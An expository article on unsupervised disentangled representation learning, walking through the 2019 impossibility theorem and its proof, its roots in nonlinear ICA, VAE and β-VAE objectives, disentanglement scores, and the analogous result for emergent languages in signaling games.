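# Disentangled Representations, the 2019 Impossibility Result, and Its Analogue for Emergent Communication

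## Factors of variation, disentangled representations and signaling games

A disentangled representation encodes each underlying property of the data in its own coordinate. For pictures of objects, one number might represent the object's color and another its position, so repainting the object would change only the first. During the 2010s, many machine-learning researchers hoped that neural networks could learn such encodings from data without labels for properties like color or position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about both the method and the data. *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues, 2021) then made the same argument about artificial agents that invent a language,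 namely that balanced data does not determine which features the parts of a message should stand for.

Both results rest on the same few concepts, and a world with four objects in it is enough to explain nearly all of them.

### Four objects, two encodings

The world contains a red square, a red circle, a green square and a green circle. Its objects differ in two factors of variation, color and shape. Factors of variation are properties that vary independently in the process that produced the data.

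A generative model describes how pictures of these objects are produced in two steps. It first draws the hidden factors $z$ from $P(z)$, say with one coin flip for color and one for shape. It then draws an observation $x$ from $P(x|z)$, here by running a program that renders the chosen object as an image, perhaps with some randomness in the background. The factors are independent when $p(z) = p(z_1)\,p(z_2)$. The learner observes only $x$. In the 64-by-64-pixel color images that Kuciński and colleagues used for some of their experiments, $x$ is a list of 12,288 numbers, even when two coin flips determined everything of interest about the image.

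A representation turns that long list into a short one, whose entries are its coordinates. Here are two representations of the four objects.

| Object | Disentangled encoding | Entangled encoding |
|---|---|---|
| red square | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| red circle | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| green square | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| green circle | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the disentangled encoding, the first number gives the shape and the second gives the color, so changing one factor changes only one coordinate. In the entangled encoding, the first number still gives the shape, but the second is 0 for the red square and the green circle and 1 for the other two. Turning the red square into a red circle therefore changes both numbers. An encoding is called entangled when changing one factor changes several coordinates in this way. No information is lost, because the four objects still have four different codes, and anyone with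 the table can work out the color from the two numbers together.

Locatello and colleagues note that the field has no single accepted formal definition of disentanglement. Their theorem addresses the definition "one factor, one coordinate," which is the intuition behind the various proposals.

The factors of variation in raw data are usually entangled. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) gives the example of face photographs. Someone who wants to recognize facial expressions doesn't need to know who the person is, but identity may well account for most of the pixel differences between images.

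### Why researchers wanted disentanglement

In *Representation Learning*, a survey of how networks learn features, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) gave an early and full argument for separating factors. They noted that one set of features often has to serve several later tasks, and that it is hard to tell in advance which factors each task will depend on. For example, an encoding that drops color works for sorting objects by shape but not by color. They concluded that the safest policy is to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as possible.

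Researchers expected several benefits from disentangled representations. A person could interpret them by looking at a single coordinate and seeing what it tracks, and features learned for one task could be reused on another. Researchers also hoped that models would learn from fewer examples. Ten colors and ten shapes make a hundred kinds of object. A learner that treats every combination as a separate case needs examples of all hundred, while a learner with one coordinate for color and one for shape might need only enough examples to cover the twenty individual values. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, use the example of a small green apple. Even a very simple classifier that relies only on the shape coordinate should do equally well on small red apples and big green ones.

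In 2012 this was a hypothesis with indirect support. Bengio and colleagues pointed to two transfer-learning competitions that representation-learning algorithms had won in 2011. Those wins showed that learned features transfer, but not whether they transfer because the factors are separated.

Learning disentangled representations without labels was appealing because labels cost money and unlabeled images are nearly free. It also seemed possible, because factors tend to vary independently and only a few of them change from one moment of a real scene to the next, so they ought to leave statistical traces. Bengio and colleagues wanted to exploit those traces "using vast quantities of unlabeled examples". Alongside the data, they proposed using general assumptions about the world that a learner could build in, for example that important properties change slowly over time, or that only a few factors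 matter for any one observation. They left open whether such assumptions were needed at all, or whether fitting a good probability model to the data would be enough. Seven years later, Locatello and colleagues showed that, for arbitrary generative models, a good fit is not enough.

### The variational autoencoder

Most of the attempts that followed used the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. A VAE compresses data into a few noisy coordinates and reconstructs the data from them. It has two parts, both neural networks. The encoder takes an image and outputs two numbers for each coordinate, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The program then draws the coordinate's value at random from the bell curve with that mean and spread. The decoder takes the drawn values and outputs a probability for every possible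 pixel value. Training adjusts both networks to raise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes and $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's distribution over images.

The first term measures reconstruction: it is high when the decoder gives high probability to the image that went in. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and equals zero when the two coincide. It compares the encoder's output with a fixed prior $p(z)$, a standard bell curve in each coordinate, with all coordinates independent. For a single coordinate the divergence works out to

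$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big).$$

This is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. A coordinate with those settings for every image carries no information. If the encoder places an image at $\mu = 1$ with a spread of only $\sigma = 0.1$, precise enough for the decoder to use, the penalty is about 2.3. Keeping a coordinate informative therefore lowers the total loss only where the gain in reconstruction exceeds the penalty.

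The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues raises the price. It multiplies the second term by a number β greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

At β = 4 the penalty for the same coordinate is about 9.2. Higgins and colleagues reasoned that a tight limit on capacity forces the network toward an efficient code, that the prior pushes the coordinates toward independence, and that together these pressures should lead the network to give each independent factor its own coordinate. They did not prove this hypothesis.

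Later work decomposed the second term to see what β does. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, write the term's average over the data as the sum of the information that the code carries about the image and the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. A larger β penalizes both more heavily. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the term more finely and credited β-VAE's success to one component, the total correlation, which measures how strongly the code's coordinates depend on one another statistically.

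On a dataset of celebrity faces, with β set to 250, Higgins and colleagues found separate coordinates for head angle, emotion and hair style, whereas an ordinary VAE mixed head angle with emotion, glasses and gender. Reconstructions were somewhat worse, because a narrow code loses fine detail. There was also no formula for β. They used 5 for images of chairs and 20 for computer-generated faces, and recommended choosing it either by looking at the results or with a score that requires some labels. Choosing β therefore reintroduced some human knowledge about the factors.

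They also saw that independent coordinates need not be disentangled, as the table of four objects shows. If the four objects are equally common, the second number of the entangled encoding is 0 half the time, whatever the first number is. Its coordinates are therefore as independent as those of the disentangled encoding, so a preference for independence gives no reason to pick one encoding over the other.

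### Signaling games

An encoding can also be a message. In a signaling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, a sender sees an object and sends a message, and a receiver must identify the object from it. The players start without a shared dictionary. In recent experiments, both players are neural networks trained together to improve their joint success, and the code they develop is an emergent language. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov et al., 2020), each object has two to four attributes with between 4 and 100 values each, and the receiver has to reconstruct every attribute from a short string of symbols.

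The set-up closely resembles an autoencoder, with the sender as the encoder, the receiver as the decoder, and the symbols of the message as the coordinates. Replacing 0 with *a* and 1 with *b* in the table turns the two encodings into two languages. The disentangled language sends *aa* for the red square, *ba* for the red circle, *ab* for the green square and *bb* for the green circle. It is compositional because changing one feature of the object changes one symbol of the message, much as going from "red square" to "green square" changes one English word. The entangled language sends *aa*, *bb*, *ab* and *ba* for the same objects in the same order. It is not compositional, because going from the red square to the red circle changes both symbols.

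Kuciński and colleagues, who use the same two languages, define "compositional" relative to a list of features. The entangled language is not compositional relative to color and shape, but it is relative to shape and the odd property of being either a red square or a green circle. Linguists use the word much more broadly. Chaabouni and colleagues acknowledge that natural languages do more than set independent symbols side by side, but defend the simple notion as adequate for current research on emergent languages.

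Players win the game every time with either language. With two letters and two positions, there are 24 ways to give the four objects different messages, and 8 of them are compositional for color and shape. This proportion shrinks fast as the number of colors and shapes grows. With four colors, four shapes and four letters, still in two positions, there are about 21 trillion ways to give the objects different messages, of which 1,152 are compositional.

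### Inductive bias and identifiability

Success at the game does not determine which of these codes a pair of agents ends up with, so an inductive bias has to. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. It can be in the network's architecture or in the objective, as the β of a β-VAE is. A learner needs such a preference to choose among the 24 codes, but the bias helps only when it favors the true solution. Locatello and colleagues therefore ask that the method favor a particular set of solutions and that the data be of a kind for which those solutions are the true ones.

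Hidden factors are identifiable if unlimited data would determine them, up to their order and a rescaling of each. Order and scale don't affect disentanglement, so an encoding can list color before or after shape and give size in inches or centimeters. Formally, a model is identifiable when different hidden settings always produce different distributions of observations.

Here is a simple case where this fails. Suppose a machine flips two hidden coins that may be biased and lights a lamp only when both land heads. After watching long enough, an observer learns that the lamp lights 30 percent of the time. The coins' probabilities of heads could be 0.5 and 0.6, or 0.4 and 0.75. More flips would make the 30 percent estimate more precise, but the observer would need information from a source other than the lamp to determine each coin's probability.

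### Three scores

To compare encodings that fall between the extremes, researchers need numbers, and two of the three scores in this section rest on mutual information. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) defines this as

$$I(c;z) = H(z) - H(z|c),$$

where $H(z)$, the entropy of $z$, measures how uncertain $z$ is, and $H(z|c)$ measures how uncertain it remains for someone who knows $c$. The outcome of a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A coordinate that reveals the outcome shares 1 bit with it, and an unrelated coordinate shares none.

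The mutual information gap, or MIG, comes from Chen and colleagues. For each factor, find the coordinate that tells the most about it and the one that tells the second most, subtract, and divide by the factor's entropy. Then average over the $K$ factors:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{\text{best}};v_k) - I(z_{\text{second}};v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. The subtraction penalizes encodings in which more than one coordinate is informative about the same factor. An encoding that spreads color over two coordinates, or repeats it in both, could score well if only the best coordinate counted, but it scores badly on the gap.

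Chaabouni and colleagues based positional disentanglement on MIG, but it compares attributes for each message position instead of latent dimensions for each factor. At each position, the second-highest mutual information between the symbol and any attribute is subtracted from the highest, and the difference is divided by the position's entropy. The score is the average over positions.

Topographic similarity is the rank correlation, across all pairs of objects, between the number of features in which the two objects differ and the number of single-symbol edits needed to turn one object's message into the other's. Chaabouni and colleagues trace the measure to Brighton and Kirby's 2006 article *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings*.

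The compositional language scores 1 on all three metrics. For the entangled language, assume the four objects are equally common. The first symbol gives 1 bit about shape and nothing about color. The second symbol alone gives no information about either, because each of its values covers one red object and one green one, one square and one circle. MIG is therefore 1 for shape and 0 for color, which averages to 0.5. Positional disentanglement is 1 for the first position and 0 for the second, which also averages to 0.5. The two red objects differ only in shape, as do the two green ones, but the messages within each of these pairs differ in both symbols. The two pairs of objects that differ in both color and shape have messages that differ in only one symbol. Topographic similarity, the correlation across all six pairs of objects, is −0.5.

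Oddly, MIG gives *shape* the maximum score and color zero, even though shape is the factor whose change alters two coordinates at once. MIG measures which coordinates carry information about a factor, whereas the definition of disentanglement concerns which coordinates change when the factor does.

The scores can also differ widely for the same language. Chaabouni and colleagues wrote a miniature language with three-symbol messages for objects with two attributes, in which the first two symbols jointly encode one attribute and the third encodes the other. Its positional disentanglement is a perfect 1, but its topographic similarity is 0.82. Its MIG would be 0.5, since two symbols carry equal information about the first attribute. Two other miniature languages both score 0.75 on topographic similarity but 0.79 and 0.43 on positional disentanglement. Across all the languages that their trained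 agents developed, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.08. Kuciński and colleagues also calculated that a random one-to-one language with two-symbol messages and five letters has an expected topographic similarity of up to 0.2, so a score in that range is not evidence of structure.

All three scores require the true factors, which appear in their formulas. Chen and colleagues could compute MIG because they worked with images that a program had rendered, such as simple flat shapes in 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis. More recently, *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) also scores VAEs with MIG on artificial data whose hidden variables are known, and it describes the penalty on total correlation as an inductive bias. Nobody has a list of the factors for a collection of ordinary photographs, so nobody can compute the score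 for them, although learning without labels was meant for data of this kind. In signaling games the experimenter designs the objects and always has a list, so the scores measure agreement with that list. If the experimenter replaces color with the property of being a red square or a green circle, the entangled language scores 1 on all three.

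## The proof that unlabeled data cannot single out the factors

The table of four objects contained an entangled encoding whose coordinates were as independent as those of the disentangled one. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that for any set of two or more independent, continuous factors, there are infinitely many other sets with exactly the same distribution in which every new factor depends on every old one.

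### The theorem

Their Theorem 1 is as follows. Let $d > 1$, and let the factors $\mathbf{z} = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ have any distribution $P$ whose density is a product, $p(\mathbf{z}) = \prod_{i=1}^d p(z_i)$. Then infinitely many bijective functions $f$ map the support of $\mathbf{z}$ to itself in such a way that

$$\frac{\partial f_i(\mathbf{u})}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

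and

$$P(\mathbf{z} \le \mathbf{u}) = P(f(\mathbf{z}) \le \mathbf{u}) \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{u} \text{ in the support.}$$

The product form means that the factors are independent. The support is the set of values they can take, and a bijective function pairs each setting of the old factors with exactly one setting of the new ones, so no information is lost. The partial derivative is the rate at which new factor $i$ changes when old factor $j$ changes and the other old factors stay fixed. These rates are all nonzero, except perhaps on a set of settings with probability zero. Changing any one old factor therefore changes all the new ones, and Locatello and colleagues call two such sets of factors completely entangled. The last condition means that the old and new factors have the same joint distribution. The theorem needs $d > 1$ because a single factor has no other factors to mix with.

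### How the proof builds the rival factors

The proof constructs $f$ explicitly, in four steps.

The first step replaces each factor with its percentile, $g_i(\mathbf{v}) = P(z_i \le v_i)$. If 84 percent of objects are smaller than a given object, its size becomes 0.84. Percentiles of a continuous quantity are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every factor now has a uniform distribution, whatever its original distribution. The factors stay independent because the step transforms each one separately.

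The second step turns each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian (bell curve) variable by applying $h_i(\mathbf{v}) = \psi^{-1}(v_i)$, where $\psi(t)$ is the share of the area under the bell curve that lies below $t$. A percentile of 0.50 becomes 0, and a percentile of 0.84 becomes about 0.99.

The mixing happens in the third step, which multiplies the Gaussian variables by an orthogonal matrix $A$ with no zero entries. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect space without changing any lengths. The joint density of $d$ independent standard Gaussian variables is

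$$\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}} \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{y}\|^2\big),$$

which depends only on the distance $\|\mathbf{y}\|$ from the origin. The cloud of points is perfectly round, so it looks the same after any rotation or reflection. Each new variable is a blend of all the old ones, and yet the new variables are again independent standard Gaussians.

The fourth step undoes the second and then the first, which returns the variables to the distribution they started with. The whole function is

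$$f(\mathbf{u}) = g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(A\,h(g(\mathbf{u})))\big).$$

The chain rule confirms that $f$ mixes everything. Write $G_i$ for the combined effect of the first two steps on factor $i$. Then

$$\frac{\partial f_i(\mathbf{u})}{\partial u_j} = A_{ij}\,\frac{G_j'(u_j)}{G_i'(f_i(\mathbf{u}))}.$$

Both slopes are positive wherever the factors have positive density, and $A_{ij}$ is not zero, so neither is the product.

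The remaining step is to find infinitely many suitable matrices. Locatello and colleagues use Householder matrices, which represent reflections. For each number $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5, they form the vector $\mathbf{v}$ whose first entry is $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and whose other entries are all $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(d-1)}$, and set $A = I - 2\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{T}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each $\alpha$ gives a different matrix and hence a different set of rival factors.

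"Completely entangled" requires only that no rate be zero, so the condition can hold even when the factors are barely mixed. With two factors and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the off-diagonal entries of $A$ are −0.02, and the new factors are almost the same as the old ones, except that the second is reversed. Other members of the family mix the factors thoroughly. At $\alpha \approx 0.146$, all four entries have size 0.71, so both old factors contribute equally to each new one.

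### A disc with two factors

Suppose a program generates pictures of a disc on a black background. The first factor is the disc's horizontal position, from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and the second is its brightness, from 0 for dark gray to 1 for white. The program samples both factors uniformly and independently.

Since the factors are already uniform, the first step of the proof changes nothing. With $\alpha = 0.25$ the vector $\mathbf{v}$ is (0.5, 0.866), and the recipe gives

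$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.866 \\ -0.866 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A mid-gray disc in the center has position and brightness (0.50, 0.50), which correspond to Gaussian values of (0, 0). The matrix leaves these unchanged, and the last step converts them back to (0.50, 0.50). If the disc moves to 0.84 and its brightness stays the same, the Gaussian values become (0.994, 0). The matrix turns these into (0.497, −0.861), and the last step converts them to their bell-curve percentiles, about 0.69 and 0.19.

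| Picture | Position, brightness | Alternative pair |
|---|---|---|
| center, mid-gray | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| right, mid-gray | 0.84, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.19 |
| center, bright | 0.50, 0.84 | 0.19, 0.31 |
| right, bright | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.36, 0.09 |

Changing either position or brightness changes both numbers of the alternative pair. But across all pictures, the alternative pair has the same distribution as position and brightness. Its first number is below 0.3 in 30 percent of pictures, its second is below 0.5 in 50 percent, and both conditions hold in 15 percent, as expected for independent uniform variables.

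Position and brightness are also entangled when measured in the alternative factors. A mirror reflection undoes itself when repeated, so $A$ is its own inverse, and therefore so is $f$. If the first alternative factor moves from 0.50 to 0.84 while the second stays at 0.50, the disc's position moves to 0.69 and its brightness falls to 0.19.

### Two programs that make the same pictures

The original generative model is a program that draws a position and a brightness and renders the disc. The rival factors give a second program, which draws two uniform numbers $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$, applies $f$ to turn them into a position and a brightness, and renders the disc with the same code. The position and brightness passed to the rendering code have the same distribution in both programs, so the pictures also have the same distribution, $P(\mathbf{x})$.

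Suppose a learner, shown only the pictures, finds an encoder whose two coordinates are position and brightness. This encoder is perfectly disentangled if the first program made the pictures, but entangled if the second did, because changing $\hat z_1$ alone then moves the disc and darkens it, which changes both coordinates. An encoder that outputs $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ is disentangled for the second program and entangled for the first. No encoder is disentangled for both, and the learner cannot tell from the pictures which program made them.

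More pictures do not help distinguish the two programs, because both have the same $P(\mathbf{x})$. A larger sample only gives a better estimate of $P(\mathbf{x})$, and an infinite one would only give it exactly. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, contrast this with learning from labels. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a new example using the labels of the most similar old ones, approaches the best achievable accuracy as its data grow. They add that no model can find a disentangled representation from samples of $P(\mathbf{x})$ alone, even with infinite data. That wording goes slightly beyond the proof, which shows only that finding the right factors cannot be guaranteed. An encoder can still find them by luck or through a preference that happens to favor them.

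Both programs make the same pictures, so their factors can only be told apart by intervening on them. Suppose each program has a dial for each of its two numbers. Turning the first dial slides the disc in the first program, but slides and dims it in the second. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) explains that a statistical model specifies a single probability distribution, whereas a causal model represents a set of them, one for each possible intervention. A learner that only sees pictures observes a single distribution, which is consistent with many causal models.

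### Why the method and the data both need a bias

Suppose a designer builds a preference into the learner, so that among encoders that fit equally well it always picks the one that outputs position and brightness. This choice is correct for pictures from the first program but wrong for pictures from the second, because the learner receives the same data in both cases and so makes the same choice. Any other fixed preference likewise gives the wrong result for one program in some pair. To guarantee a correct choice, the designer therefore also has to assume something about the data, in this case that they come from programs like the first.

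An assumption about the data is not enough by itself either. Even if every collection of pictures came from programs of the first kind, a learner with no inductive bias would have no basis for choosing among infinitely many encoders that fit equally well, nearly all of them entangled. Locatello and colleagues therefore call for inductive biases on both the learner and the data.

The argument also applies to methods that already seemed to work. When Higgins and colleagues found separate coordinates for head angle and emotion in photographs of faces, the pressure toward independent coordinates could not fully explain the result, since coordinates that completely entangle the factors can be just as independent. Unless it was luck, something else about the network, its training or the photographs must have favored that solution. Locatello recalls that the group's work started from the theorem,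 and that the group originally planned to identify which bias made disentanglement possible in existing methods and use it to build a better method.

### What statisticians already knew

The theorem has a long history in independent component analysis (ICA), the recovery of statistically independent sources from observed mixtures. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, illustrate the task with a cocktail party. Several people talk at once, each microphone records a mixture of their voices, and the analyst wants to recover each voice.

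In linear ICA each recording is a weighted sum of the sources, $\mathbf{x} = A\mathbf{s}$, where the matrix $A$ now holds the unknown weights. If the sources are Gaussian, the weights can't be recovered, because the means and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution and don't contain enough information to fix the weights. With two microphones, the covariance matrix has three distinct entries, while the weight matrix has four. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the general count as roughly $n^2/2$ equations for $n^2$ unknowns. The recordings leave a rotation undetermined, since rotating the sources by any angle and the weights back by the same angle doesn't change the distribution of the recordings. The round Gaussian cloud in the third step of the proof has the same symmetry.

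Non-Gaussian sources lack this rotational symmetry. Two independent uniform sources, for example, fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where the coordinates are not independent, because a point near the right-hand corner must have a vertical coordinate near the middle. An analyst can therefore tell that the axes are wrong and turn them until the dependence vanishes. The analyst can also search for the blends that look least like a bell curve, because a blend of independent sources tends to be closer to one than the sources are. Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s that this kind of recovery is possible in principle. Linear ICA determines the sources up to order and scale as long as at most one of them is Gaussian.

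The guarantee disappears once the mixing can be nonlinear. If any smooth distortion is allowed, the mixing could bend the square into a round Gaussian cloud, rotate the cloud, and bend it back into a square. The first two steps of Locatello and colleagues' proof perform the bend into a Gaussian cloud. This creates the one case that linear ICA cannot handle, whatever distributions the factors had at the start.

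Darmois reached the same conclusion by a different route in 1952. Take people's heights and weights, which are strongly related, and replace each weight by its percentile among people of exactly the same height. At every height these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so knowing someone's height gives no information about their percentile. Height and this percentile are therefore independent components that together determine weight. The same construction works starting from weight or body-mass index, and each starting point gives a different pair of independent components for the same data. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, a 1999 article by Hyvärinen and Pajunen, extended the construction to any number of variables and showed that there are always infinitely many solutions unless the mixing functions are restricted. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls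 the consequence an "absurd case", in which independence alone would let an analyst declare any observed variable a source.

Hyvärinen and colleagues call the 2019 theorem "a slight variation" on Darmois, and they call the 1999 article "a slight generalization". Locatello and colleagues wrote that their result was perhaps unsurprising to readers who knew the literature on ICA or causality. They said the new part was the explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other. Darmois's construction starts from the observed variables, and its first component is simply one of those variables or its percentile. The construction of Locatello and colleagues changes the hidden factors and leaves the rendering process as it is. It therefore covers noisy pictures, and pictures in which two factors produce thousands of pixel values, whereas the classical version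 of nonlinear ICA assumes an invertible mixing with as many observed variables as sources.

Gresele and colleagues discuss this map as the "rotated-Gaussian" member of a wider class, the functions that rearrange the sources without changing their distribution, and they credit the 1999 article with recognizing that class as an obstacle. The mathematics was mostly old, but many designers of disentanglement methods were still pushing coordinates toward independence and hoping that the true factors would follow. The theorem showed in their own terms why independence could not be enough. The problem is especially plain for a VAE because its prior is already a standard bell curve in each coordinate, so a rotation alone turns one set of factors that fits the prior into another.

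### What the theorem leaves open

As stated, the theorem covers only independent, continuous factors. Discrete factors, such as the four objects' colors and shapes, have no density and need a separate argument based on permutations. For dependent factors, Locatello and colleagues said only, in a footnote, that they expected a similar result. Darmois's trick supports that expectation. Suppose that discs near the right edge tend to be brighter. Replacing each disc's brightness with its percentile among discs at the same position gives two independent variables, and the rest of the proof can proceed from there. Gresele and colleagues conclude more generally that no assumption about the overall distribution of the factors is enough when each observation is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Successive video frames don't meet that condition, nor do pictures with a label or time stamp,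 and several later theorems use such extra information to recover the factors.

A more important limit is that the theorem concerns arbitrary generative models. It shows that no method works for every process that could have produced the data, and one process on which a method fails is enough to rule that method out. A method could still succeed on every dataset anyone ever collects without contradicting the theorem. The theorem does not estimate how likely the rival factors are to be the true ones or how often a given method will fail.

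The rival factors may seem contrived, since nobody would normally describe a disc by converting its position and brightness into Gaussian variables, reflecting them and converting them back. Gresele and colleagues made this objection more precise. In the second program, the code that turns the factors into pictures has to make these conversions, so it has the factors' distribution built into it. They call such solutions "non-generic" and appeal to a principle from causal inference, that the separate parts of a natural process should carry no information about one another. For example, guests at a cocktail party don't choose where to stand to suit the microphones.

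This intuition proved hard to turn into a test. An existing criterion, information-geometric causal inference, requires that where a process stretches its inputs most be unrelated to where inputs are most common. But when the inputs are uniform, no region is more common than any other, so every process passes. Position and brightness are uniform, as is the alternative pair, so both programs pass. Gresele and colleagues proved that the criterion fails to identify the sources in general.

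Their own criterion compares the directions in which the different factors push the observation. It requires these directions to be at right angles at every setting of the factors, which they write as

$$\log |J| = \sum_{i=1}^n \log \left\| \frac{\partial \mathbf{x}}{\partial s_i} \right\|,$$

where $|J|$ is the absolute determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives. To apply it to the disc, suppose that the observation is just the pair of numbers for position and brightness. In the first program, the factors push the observation along the two axes, which are 90 degrees apart. In the second, when the alternative factors stand at (0.84, 0.50), their pushes are about 102 degrees apart, so the criterion rejects that program. Gresele and colleagues proved that it rejects most rotated-Gaussian rivals when the true process preserves angles and at least one factor is not Gaussian. They also trained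 networks to find Darmois's solution for 1,000 random angle-preserving mixtures of two sources, and all the solutions violated the criterion.

The condition about Gaussian factors matters because if position and brightness both followed standard bell curves, the second program would contain only the reflection $A$, the pushes would stay at right angles, and the program would satisfy the criterion. Some rivals are also descriptions that people commonly use. For example, if a disc's horizontal and vertical offsets from the center of the picture are independent Gaussian variables with the same spread, then its distance and direction from the center are also independent. People use both descriptions, and moving the disc sideways generally changes both its distance and its direction. Gresele and colleagues note that their criterion cannot distinguish between the two descriptions in this case.

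The complaint is reasonable, but it does not refute the theorem. Someone who dismisses the second program as contrived prefers simple rendering processes, which is a bias in the method, and expects the world to have simple ones, which is an assumption about the data. Locatello and colleagues wrote in the original paper that learning disentangled representations without labels may still be possible in practice, because real generative models may have structure that a suitable bias could exploit. In the 2020 commentary they added that some models may naturally converge on the true factors instead of the rivals.

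More recent theory has mostly looked for such structure. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) assumes the factors are independent in how they act on the observation, not in how they are distributed, and *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) relies on an orthogonality condition. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) studies how much data is needed to recover the factors when there is enough structure to make recovery possible. It still starts from the 1999 result that without such structure there are infinitely many solutions.

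## Assumptions under which the factors can be recovered

The mixing step in the 2019 proof leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged, so a theorem that guarantees recovery needs a further assumption to rule it out. One approach gives the learner more than separate pictures, such as time stamps or pictures that come in pairs. Another uses only separate pictures but restricts how the factors can produce them.

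### Labels, time and pairs

Suppose that every picture of a disc carries a label, day or night, and that the disc's brightness varies more by day. To keep the arithmetic easy, let position $p$ and brightness $b$ be independent and follow bell curves centered on zero. Both have a variance of 1 at night, and by day the variance of brightness rises to 4. A rival program uses factors rotated by 45 degrees, $(p+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(b-p)/\sqrt{2}$. Their covariance is

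$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{Var}(b) - \mathrm{Var}(p)\big),$$

which is 0 at night and 1.5 by day. The rival factors are therefore independent at night but have a correlation of 0.6 by day, and a learner that looks for factors independent under both labels can reject them. Pictures from only one of the two times could not settle the matter, because the factors are Gaussian and linear ICA cannot separate Gaussian factors.

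The label does not reveal the value of either factor. It helps because the distribution of brightness changes with it while the independence of the factors does not. In general, theorems of this kind assume

$$p(\mathbf{s}\,|\,u) = \prod_{i=1}^n p(s_i\,|\,u),$$

where $u$ is an auxiliary variable that the learner usually observes. Gresele and colleagues give a time stamp, a class label and the index of an environment as examples.

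Hyvärinen and Morioka proved an early theorem of this kind in 2016, for signals whose statistics change over time. They cut a recording into segments and trained a network to tell which segment each moment came from. To do this well, the network must learn the features in which the segments differ, and the theorem shows that linear ICA can then unmix those features into functions of single sources. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues extended the idea to VAEs in 2020 by letting the prior depend on the label $u$. For two Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change, their theorem requires at least five values of the label, with sufficiently varied effects on the prior.

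Pairs of pictures help more directly. Sliding a disc without changing its brightness changes both alternative factors from the 2019 proof. If a learner knows that only one factor differs between the pictures before and after the slide, it can therefore rule out those alternatives. Locatello, Poole and colleagues showed in 2020 that the learner need not know which factors changed between the two pictures, as long as it knows how many did.

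Researchers call such partial information weak supervision, and different kinds guarantee different properties. Shu and colleagues, also in 2020, split disentanglement into two requirements. For example, a coordinate for brightness should stay fixed whenever brightness does, and changing only brightness should not change any other coordinate. Pairs of images with the same brightness can guarantee the first requirement, but the coordinate for position may still change with brightness.

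Interventions are another source of information, and they can work even when the factors influence one another. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions required by the theorems closest to its own setting. Each intervention must act on exactly one factor and cut that factor off from its usual causes. The interventions must come in matched pairs with sufficiently different effects, the samples must be independent, and the number of factors must be known. Video of a moving robot may violate several of these conditions at once; for example, successive frames are not independent samples. The paper therefore pursues the weaker goal of recovering a group of factors without contamination from outside the group, although the coordinates within the group may remain mixed with one another.

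All these methods depend on how the data was collected. Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, objects that auxiliary information is not always available. For example, a large collection of photographs from the internet seldom contains pairs known to differ in only one factor.

### Local isometry

Separate, unlabeled pictures can be enough if the process that makes them is well behaved. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, proved this under two conditions. The process has to be locally isometric, which means that a small step in the factors changes the picture by a step of the same length, whatever its direction and wherever it starts. If $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the picture with respect to the factors, the condition is

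$$J^{T}J = I.$$

The factors also have to be non-Gaussian enough for linear ICA to separate them.

Both conditions are necessary to stop the mixing step in the 2019 proof. If the factors are Gaussian, the rival program adds only a reflection, which preserves lengths as well as angles, so the rival program is not ruled out.

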